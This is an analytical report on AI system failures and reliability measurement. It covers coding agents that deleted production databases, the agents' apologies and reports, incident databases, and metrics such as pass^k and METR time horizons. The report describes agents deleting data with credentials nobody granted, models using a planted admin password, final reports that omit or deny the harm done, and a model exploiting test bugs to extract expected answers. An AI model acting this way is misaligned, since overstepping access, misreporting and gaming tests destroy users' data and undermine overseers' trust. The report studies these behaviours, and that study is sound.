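The PocketOS agent made two separate errors. It deleted production data, possibly because it guessed wrong about the volume. Even if the guess had been right, the agent would still have deleted a volume without being asked, using a token that nobody had given it for that purpose. Anthropic keeps an internal log of similar actions, including attempts to alter the structure of a production database. It attributes them to models being "overeager" and says it had documented the pattern in Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using.

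Smaller models do this too. Kaya and colleagues gave agents limited database permissions and left an administrator's password in a table. Qwen3.5-9B saw the password in 70 trials and used it in 20, and Gemma-4-12B saw it in 34 and used it in four, mostly after the database had refused a request.

The agent's search for a token therefore looks like a tendency to go beyond its task, which is a form of misalignment. A competence failure then made the result far worse. The agent might still count as aligned under Christiano's definition, because it was apparently trying to solve its user's problem.

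The full record of each session would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could check whether the freeze instruction was still in the model's context, then restart the model just before the deletion and change one fact or rule at a time, as AISI did with Mythos 5. According to Wang and colleagues, incident reports seldom give the details this requires, such as the model's version, its standing instructions or the output it received just before the harmful step.

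Wang and colleagues therefore rebuilt incidents from public reports. Their version of the Replit case has a code freeze, a bug to fix and a test suite that wipes a table in the production database. Current models destroyed the records in about half of the sessions, but in none of the 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database. The result varied by model, and GPT-5.6-luna left the records intact in 60 repeated sessions. Two commercial products, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, asked for permission and destroyed nothing. The experiment supports blaming the shared database, but the test suite is a reconstruction, and Lemkin's agent had named a different command.

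The researchers then took the rebuilt incidents that each model had most often repeated, and changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Sessions with harm, across five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| A neutral note after each tool's output | 83% to 98% |
| A note stating the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| A note stating the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |
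| The user repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |

Mythos 5 had usually stopped when the researchers repeated a rule, but not when they gave it the facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed nearly the opposite pattern, which suggests that it hadn't worked out what its command would do. The comparison is rough, since the researchers could repeat a rule only in incidents that had one, but the transcripts also support this interpretation. In 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent never named the hazard before acting, although in 64 of them it had already received output that revealed the hazard.

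Inability explains some models' behaviour less well than others'. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still chose the harmful step in 22 of 49 harmful sessions when a warning appeared immediately before it, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 15 of 49. They may have disregarded the warning or failed to connect it with the command they were about to run, so the same deletion can have different causes in different models.

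### What an agent's confession is worth

News reports about both deletions relied heavily on the agents' own explanations. Replit's agent called its deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment", and Cursor's wrote, "I violated every principle I was given".

A model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, by producing a likely continuation of the conversation. After an agent deletes a database, the conversation contains the command, evidence of the damage, and an angry question from the user about why it happened. A full apology is a likely continuation whether the model misunderstood the situation or ignored a rule. The conversation doesn't record why the model chose the command, except in any reasoning it wrote beforehand. "Panicked" is how a person might explain such a mistake, and the word isn't evidence that anything like panic occurred.

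The Cursor agent's reply, which Crane presented as a list of the safety rules it had broken, quoted only one rule on destructive actions. That rule was about git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The agent stretched the rule to cover what it had done. It also said it had expected to affect only staging. That may be true, but it could equally be a plausible reason it came up with afterwards.

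Agents' routine reports often err in the other direction. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. Agents may report success by default when they finish a task, but agree with an accusation when they face one.

Replit's agent was also wrong about the rollback, but there is little reason to call that a lie. It lacked the documentation, and its claim made the damage look worse than it was, which would not have helped hide it. The invented reports and data that Lemkin described would be better evidence of deception, if the agent knew they were false.

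### How often agents destroy data

Wang and colleagues found 63 agent incidents that met their criteria in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Many were researchers' demonstrations of attacks. Of the 72 that caused harm in real use, 62 involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. In 23 of the 72, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, and in seven it broke an explicit instruction. AI models assigned these causes from summaries of the reports, and a second labelling agreed on 55 of the 72. If the labels are roughly right, agents caused more of the reported harm by misreading the situation than by disobeying instructions.

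Other collections give different totals because they use different criteria. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has 487 records going back to 2022. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 547 safety failures of coding assistants and found data loss in 31%. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 207 incidents and exploits involving files. Of the reports that indicated whether the files could be recovered, 40% described a permanent loss of some or all of them. People are more likely to report a serious loss than a minor one, so these percentages probably overstate how bad a typical failure is.

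None of these counts comes with the number of sessions in which an agent could have destroyed something valuable. Thirty-two data losses would be a terrible record over 10,000 such sessions but a very good one over 100 million. Without that number, the rise since 2025 could come from wider use or more thorough reporting as easily as from worse behaviour. Anthropic has graded the harm in real coding sessions, but it chose sessions that its safety systems had already flagged (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*), so the results give no overall rate.

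Benchmarks give failure rates, but only for test tasks. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks, though many of these changes may be harmless. The five models in Wang and colleagues' main experiment caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions that contained the reported hazard, and in at most 1% of sessions without it. These figures are for situations that had already led to an incident, so they don't apply to ordinary work.

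In the experiment, differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. Older or weaker models repeated 23 incidents that all five models avoided, so some mistakes do disappear as models improve. But Claude Code and Codex both failed one of the rebuilt incidents in every session. The user's files were stored online, with only empty placeholders on the computer, and the agents copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals.

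## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The sepsis alarm, Zillow's pricing algorithm, Waymo's cars, Whisper, the legal research tools and the coding agents do different jobs, but several causes recur in their failures.

| Case | What the test measured | What the task needed | How it failed | Who found it, and how soon | Did a repair work? | Does inability explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
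| Sepsis alarm, version 1 | How well it ranked past patients, with sepsis identified from billing codes | A warning before staff suspected sepsis | It relied partly on signs that doctors had already acted | Michigan researchers, about three years after release | Largely, though most alarms are still wrong | Yes |
| Zillow's house buying | Error on homes in general | Resale prices months ahead, for homes whose owners accepted | Owners took offers that were too high, and the market turned | Zillow, from its losses, after about three years | No, the service closed | Probably, though managers may have raised the offers |
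| Waymo's cars at school buses | Crashes per mile | Staying stopped for every loading bus | Making way for the bus took priority over waiting | Waymo and outsiders, about a month after the faulty release | Partly, as violations continued | Mostly |
| Whisper in medical notes | Share of words wrong | A record of only what people said | It filled pauses and unclear sound with likely text | Outside researchers, seven months after release | Partly | Yes |
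| Legal research tools | Whether linked citations were real | Law that supports the user's point | The search or the model mistook what a case held | Opposing lawyers, in one case within nine days, and Stanford researchers in 2024 | Partly: fewer invented cases, but still misread ones | Mostly, though training also rewards guessing |
| Coding agents | Share of coding tasks completed | Finished work, with live data left alone | They ran destructive commands and had access to live data | Their users, almost at once | Partly: new limits protect the data, but agents still make the mistake | Only in part |

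### Tests that were easier than the task

In all six cases, people tested something that was easier to measure than the task. Hospital records showed when a clinician stepped in to treat sepsis, but not when a warning would have helped. A computer can count wrong words or check a link in seconds, but judging whether a medical note or a legal argument is faithful to its source takes a trained reader. The coding agents fit this pattern least well, because tests of finished software measure much of what users want. But those tests don't check whether the agent destroyed anything along the way, and users take for granted that it won't.

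Deploying a system can also change the data it receives. The only clear example is Zillow, where the company's own offers determined which houses it bought. Whisper and the first sepsis model also ran on data unlike the data used to evaluate them, but deployment did not cause the difference. Waymo's cars encountered the same kinds of buses before and after the software changed.

Rare events did most of the harm in four cases: a stopped bus, an invented sentence, one false citation in a brief and one command in a long session. Such events barely affect a system's average performance. Sepsis is also rare, but its rarity did harm by making most alarms false. Zillow's losses came from thousands of ordinary purchases, so its average results did reveal the problem, but only after the company had bought the houses.

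### People who were meant to catch the errors

Most of these systems had a human fallback, but it didn't prevent the failures. Lawyers didn't have time to check all the citations, doctors using Nabla's tool had no recording to compare with the note, and Waymo's remote assistant gave the wrong answer. Zillow employed pricing analysts, but if its shareholders are right, its managers made the overpayment worse. The two coding agents had no human fallback in these incidents, since they deleted data without anyone's approval.

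Most of the patients the sepsis alarm missed at Michigan still got antibiotics in time, because staff were caring for them whether or not an alarm went off. Similarly, opposing lawyers catch false citations because they read the cases in order to win. People may catch more errors when they are doing the work themselves than when they only approve a machine's work.

### Who knew first

Outsiders first published evidence of problems with the sepsis alarm, Whisper and the legal products, but developers sometimes knew more than this suggests. Epic had begun replacing its model four months before the Michigan study appeared, and OpenAI had seen early versions of Whisper invent speakers' names.

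Waymo reported to NHTSA that its own monitoring identified an event on 22 September 2025, the date of the Atlanta incident. In October its engineers found the fault while analysing a rise in such events, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule. Three weeks later, Austin's school district wrote to Waymo about the company's 19 violations. Waymo had therefore found the fault before the letter, but it announced the recall only afterwards.

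The evidence for this pattern is also one-sided, because faults that developers quietly fix seldom become public cases. Outsiders could expose the sepsis, school bus and legal failures because they had their own records in hospital charts, bus cameras and court files.

### Different failures, different repairs

Some of the systems were much further from doing their job than others. The first sepsis model was never good enough at spotting sepsis before doctors did. Waymo's cars drive well on average but failed at a specific duty. Whisper transcribed most clips without inventing text. The coding agents failed largely because of their permissions, since an equally skilled agent with read-only access could not have deleted the records.

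Epic's second version corrected the main faults of the first and is the best example of a successful repair. Wong and colleagues found that, with both versions set to catch 60% of cases, version 1's alarms were right 7% to 14% of the time across the four health systems, and version 2's were right 13% to 26% of the time. With version 2, staff therefore have to check roughly half as many patients for each real case.

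Epic's own figures also became more trustworthy. Michigan had found version 1 much less accurate than Epic reported. For version 2, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, and the four health systems found 0.82 to 0.92.

Waymo's repair removed one cause of the violations but could not prevent the remote assistant's wrong answer on 12 January 2026. The NTSB mentions another incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

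The two repairs also faced different standards. Version 2 counts as a success because it is much better than version 1, even though it misses four in ten sepsis cases at the setting the researchers used. Waymo's fix might also be a success by that standard, since violations have probably become less frequent, but the recall was meant to end them. The stricter standard is reasonable for Waymo because a driverless car has no human driver to step in, whereas a patient the alarm misses still has a doctor.

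### Why good output misleads people

A lawyer who can summarise a difficult judgment can almost certainly say which side won. People who have one skill tend to have similar ones, so doing one task well is fair evidence that they can do a related task. Several experiments have examined what happens when people reason about AI the same way.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected nearly 19,000 judgments. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate, but the changes people did make were fairly predictable.

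The researchers argue that a benchmark score can mislead because people choose what to ask. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions, but in use the share of correct answers is:

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

The sum runs over all questions *x*. The term *t* is 1 if the model *f* answers the question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *h* is the share of people's use that goes to that question, given what they believe about the model. A model with more skills can therefore do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who recognises the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no errors. The second model seems good at mathematics in general, so the user gives it equal amounts of all three subjects, and a third of the answers are wrong. As with Zillow's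 offers, the system's own output influences which cases it receives.

Vafa and colleagues then trained a small language model to predict how people would revise their estimates, and used it to score eight larger models. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 did best. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might in medicine, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca came first with 0.392.

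That reversal is small, and all eight models are now old. With such heavy weights, the score is close to the average doubt people would have about the questions a model gets wrong, so people would have given either model a better than 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong. More importantly, people could hardly tell where any of these models would fail.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people expect AI to struggle with the same things that people do. They used 414 school mathematics problems, of which an early ChatGPT model solved 82%. The model did no better on the problems that people find easy than on the ones they find hard. Participants still expected it to do worse on the hard ones, although difficulty affected their predictions about half as much as when they were predicting a person's results. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI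 Alignment* (2025) found a similar error when people predicted choices. Their predictions of what GPT-4o would choose were closer to what humans chose than to what the model chose.

Dreyfuss and Raux also had 117 people decide 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and showed them each result. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. If half the problems were easy and half were hard, giving the easy ones to humans and the hard ones to the AI would solve 72%, compared with 66% for the AI alone. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants were giving it every problem by the end. When the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black box", 15% were.

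In another experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw useless answers from a parenting chatbot. When the mistakes were ones a reasonable person might make, 49% of the parents chose to receive a link to the chatbot afterwards, compared with 39% when the mistakes were stranger. This may help explain why a misread case or a wrong but familiar drug is so dangerous, since people are less wary after an error that looks reasonable.

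Later evidence is more mixed. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that got one, three or five of ten diagrams wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on tasks that paid 50 cents each if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents to 24 and then 21 as the errors increased. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, errors on simple diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on complex ones. The diagrams had only three to seven boxes, so a mistake on a simple one may not have seemed especially odd.

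Participants also lowered their bids by only six cents when the tool's errors rose from one in ten to five in ten, a change that lowers the expected payment by 20 cents. They had to write the tool's instructions themselves, though, so they may have allowed for their own mistakes as well.

How far these habits mislead people now depends on whether current models still fail at things people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on simple questions. People were most accurate on questions about images and least accurate on those about mathematics and following rules. The models did worst on images, with 83% right, and best on mathematics and rules, with 98%. The researchers designed the questions to make models fail, so the result shows that such reversals exist but not that they are common. *The Shared Word* (2026) found that,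 on Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the items that more people got right.

Even when a model answers one question correctly, it may fail a nearly identical one. In one set of four closely related spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models Kelly and colleagues tested failed the same puzzle, which accounted for 78 of the set's 89 failed attempts. A user who had tried only the other three would have had good reason to trust the answer to the fourth.

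Asking a model to explain its answer may not help people judge whether the answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people overestimated how often models' answers were right, and that the usual explanations did not enable them to judge accuracy. The models' own numerical confidence predicted accuracy better.

Averages can mislead even a user who never thinks of AI as a person. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, imagines a bridge with supports alternately two and eight metres apart. The supports represent tasks the AI has mastered, and in the gaps between them it has to guess. The average gap is five metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the way over the long gaps, so the average gap beneath them is:

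0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

A model can improve everywhere and still be uneven, just as doubling the number of supports halves every gap but the walker still spends 80% of the way over the longer ones. This argument assumes a benchmark that counts each gap equally. A benchmark that sampled tasks in proportion to their use would give the right average, but users still wouldn't know where the gaps were.

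The experiments bear most directly on Whisper, the legal tools and the coding agents, whose output resembles human work. They explain less about the sepsis alarm and Zillow's algorithm, which produced numbers and gained credibility from published accuracy figures. The experiments also did not study hospitals or law firms, which can run trials of a product before buying it.

### What six cases cannot show

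These six cases were chosen because the systems failed and the failures were well documented. They can show how such failures happen, but not how often. They also cannot prove that the shared causes lead to failure, because they include no successful systems for comparison. Every test is to some extent a substitute for the task, and many systems that work well have probably passed tests that were just as indirect.

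Larger collections of incidents share this weakness. *Initial Collection Methodology* describes the AI Incident Database's contents as "public incidents" rather than all known ones. It explains that American aviation companies must report accidents but no such rule covered AI, so the editors relied on events that had reached the popular or research press. Some reporting laws now exist, but they are narrow.

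Incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1,697 by September 2026. One recent entry on its front page concerned an AI scribe that falsely recorded an Australian patient as using psychedelic mushrooms. The other entries there were about people misusing technology, including police officers who tracked women with licence-plate readers. One of those came from a 2022 local news report, so a rise in new entries need not mean a rise in new incidents.

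According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), only a very small fraction of the incidents reported in the media reach the database, almost all of them through reports in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) finds that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) warns that the three collections it draws on favour sudden and legally visible events over harm that builds up slowly. For example, an AI scribe that regularly leaves out a symptom probably doesn't make the news the way one that invents drug use does.

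These biases can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI leads to more reports, but that individual failures may get less coverage as AI becomes routine.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate the three things that a count of incidents mixes together:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

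If use triples and each harm becomes twice as likely to be recorded, the number of recorded harms rises sixfold even though the system is no more dangerous.

They applied their method to chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, with one harm each. For 2025 it had 12, with an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms in total. Nearly all of that total must come from three composite entries, one of which is based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. One company's decision to publish a figure can therefore greatly change the count.

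Mengesha and colleagues use incident databases only to set a minimum for harm, and they estimate the amount of use separately. For Waymo, researchers lack the figure they need to calculate a failure rate, which is how many loading school buses its cars meet. They can calculate rates for the sepsis alarm because hospitals keep records of all their patients, including those who never developed sepsis.

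## How reliability is measured and how much testing it takes to show it

Incident reports leave out how often a system ran without trouble. A tester knows that number and can turn failures into a rate, but a rate that looks good for one step can be poor for a whole job. If an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing 100 steps is:

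0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

To finish a 100-step task 99% of the time, an agent would have to get each step right 99.99% of the time. This arithmetic assumes that mistakes are independent and never corrected, but real agents can notice an error and try again. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of them is left with errors on only 0.1% of steps, and completes the task about 90% of the time.

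### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who run an agent several times on the same task can score it in two ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.9 and k = 8, pass@8 is 0.99999999 and pass^8 is 0.43. A vendor could therefore describe the same agent as almost perfect or as failing more often than not. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test eight versions of a program and keep one that works. If eight customers ask an airline's agent the same refund question, they all need the right answer, so the airline should use pass^k.

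An ordinary benchmark score, from one run of each task, doesn't determine pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k runs of a task. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has a 90% chance of succeeding on each task every time it runs. Both score about 90%, but pass^8 is 90% for the first agent and 43% for the second.

### Four dimensions of reliability

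Rabanser and colleagues built a fuller set of measurements, with twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. To measure it for outcomes, the researchers run each of *T* tasks several times, find the share of runs that succeed (*p̂*), and calculate:

outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ − 1)²

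An airline agent that correctly approves a refund in three runs out of five has a p̂ of 0.6, so it scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04, on that task. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five, because the formula measures whether the outcome repeats, not whether it is right. Five runs give only a rough estimate: an agent that completes a task exactly half the time should score 0, but scores calculated from five runs will average 0.2. Other consistency metrics compare which actions the agent takes, in what order, and how much computing it uses.

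Robustness is how well an agent keeps its accuracy when conditions change. The researchers divide its accuracy under a disturbance by its normal accuracy and cap the result at 1. If rewording the instructions lowers accuracy from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.75.

Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence tracks its success. It has two parts, calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent succeeds, for example, on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a task the agent completed got a higher confidence rating than one it failed, which is the AUROC again. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't show which results need checking. The Brier score captures both parts by averaging the squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting success as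 1 and failure as 0. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1, so higher is better. The agent that always reports 70% scores 0.79. An agent with the same success rate that reports 95% when it succeeds and 30% when it fails scores 0.97.

Safety, which they use in a narrow sense, combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm the violation does:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

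Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a severe one. They leave safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters. The safety score has a milder form of the same problem. An agent that commits a minor violation in 8% of tasks gets the same score, 0.98, as one that commits a severe violation in 2%, though few companies would consider the two equally good.

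The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) would add recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. The deletion at PocketOS supports adding recoverability, since the harm depended heavily on whether anyone could restore the data.

### What improved and what barely did

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks and ran each task five times. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In the second, τ-bench, an agent plays an airline's customer service representative, talks to simulated customers, and can change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

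They also made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data tools returned, and had an AI model reword each instruction in five ways. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

| Measure | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Clearly better, especially in Claude models |
| Rule violations in customer service | Far fewer, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |
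| Outcome consistency | Low in all models, with little improvement |
| Discrimination | Better on τ-bench, but no better on GAIA and sometimes worse |
| Resistance to rewording | Modest gains, with large differences between models |
| Resistance to tool faults and format changes | Already close to the maximum in most models |

Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem.

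The agents coped better with broken tools than with rephrased requests. This seems counterintuitive, but the tool faults may have been easy to handle, and the researchers acknowledge that they tested only some of the changes an agent meets in practice.

Some of the apparent unreliability came from errors in the benchmark. The agents looked better calibrated on the 26 sound airline tasks than on the full set of 50, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The drawback of the smaller set is that a single task going from five successes to three lowers outcome consistency by almost 0.04.

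The researchers used one agent program for each benchmark, so other programs might give different results. An AI model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. Where they could, the researchers turned off the random choice between likely text fragments, which left variation from sources such as rounding differences in the hardware. Agents with the usual settings may therefore be less consistent than these results suggest.

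### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail, which is a reason to measure reliability separately. One objection is that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway, since a model that is always right is also always consistent and can safely report complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that developers keep making harder benchmarks.

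The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, at least for outcome consistency. Their formula can't give a score below (2 × accuracy − 1)², which is 0.04 for an agent with 60% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Improving accuracy will therefore eventually force outcome consistency up, so outcome consistency is not fully independent of capability, although they say it is.

The other dimensions have no such guarantee. A model can be 99% accurate on a benchmark and much worse when customers phrase things differently, and its remaining errors can be harmless or ruinous. Models also fail at work outside benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

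How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews all its output, but unacceptable if it works alone.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how success falls as tasks get longer, using a metric it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person takes, and the model usually works several times faster.

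METR runs a model repeatedly on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which (t/h)^β equals ¼.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon of any model. METR (2026) estimated that horizon at about 12 hours, but put the model's 80% horizon at only a little over an hour. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon. The interval is so wide partly because few tasks are hard enough to test such a model. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January 2026 take a person eight hours or more.

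Better results on easy tasks can also lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, which raises the success rate it predicts on long tasks.

Later models are too capable for these tasks to measure reliably. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored cheating. The model had exploited bugs in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting that as success would measure the model's ability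 to pass the tests rather than do the tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks where success required judgment. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the designs useful.

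The trend in time horizons is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

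METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since each comes with clear instructions and most have an automatic check for success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimated horizons on METR's scale with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR-style figures from other benchmark scores, which may account for part of the gap, but the gap is large enough to matter when deciding what to delegate.

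### A half-life for AI agents

Many jobs need a success rate far above 80%. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple way to estimate the horizon for any success rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

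chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. The calculation is the same as for the 100-step task, with minutes in place of steps. It fits an agent that must complete every part of a task and seldom recovers from a mistake.

| Success rate required | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 12 hours |
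|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 1/3 | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | About 1/7 | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | About 1/70 | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | About 1/700 | 1 minute |

Ord judged that this curve fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own, though it has one fewer adjustable number. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15, which is within the margin of error. The prediction for Opus 4.6 is much worse: the curve gives 3.9 hours, while METR measured a little over one. However, METR's measurement depends on its choice of curve, and some reasonable alternatives double the 80% horizons of recent models.

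Ord has since given up the assumption of a constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the risk of failure change during a task:

chance of success = e^(−(λt)^κ)

Here λ sets the overall risk. If κ is 1, the risk is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If κ is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

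If the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, a model with a given 50% horizon has a higher expected success rate on very long tasks. But more of its failures come early, so short tasks are riskier than Ord had estimated. With κ at 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon instead of 1/70. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that is 37 seconds instead of ten minutes.

The decline may come from mixing tasks of different difficulty rather than from agents becoming steadier as they work. Ord noted in 2025 that such a mix would produce the same pattern even if the risk were constant within each task. METR's results for GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours, support this explanation. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on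 the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every run, six runs of a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. A 50% horizon therefore reflects which tasks a model can do at least as much as chance variation between runs.

Nobody knows which curve is right for high success rates. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted the data better for seven models and METR's curve did for another seven. But Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's, and calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

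### What a clean test proves

Instead of extrapolating from a curve, a tester can run the system on the actual task and count failures. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that.

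| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 1,000 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | About 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 8 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 8,200 years |

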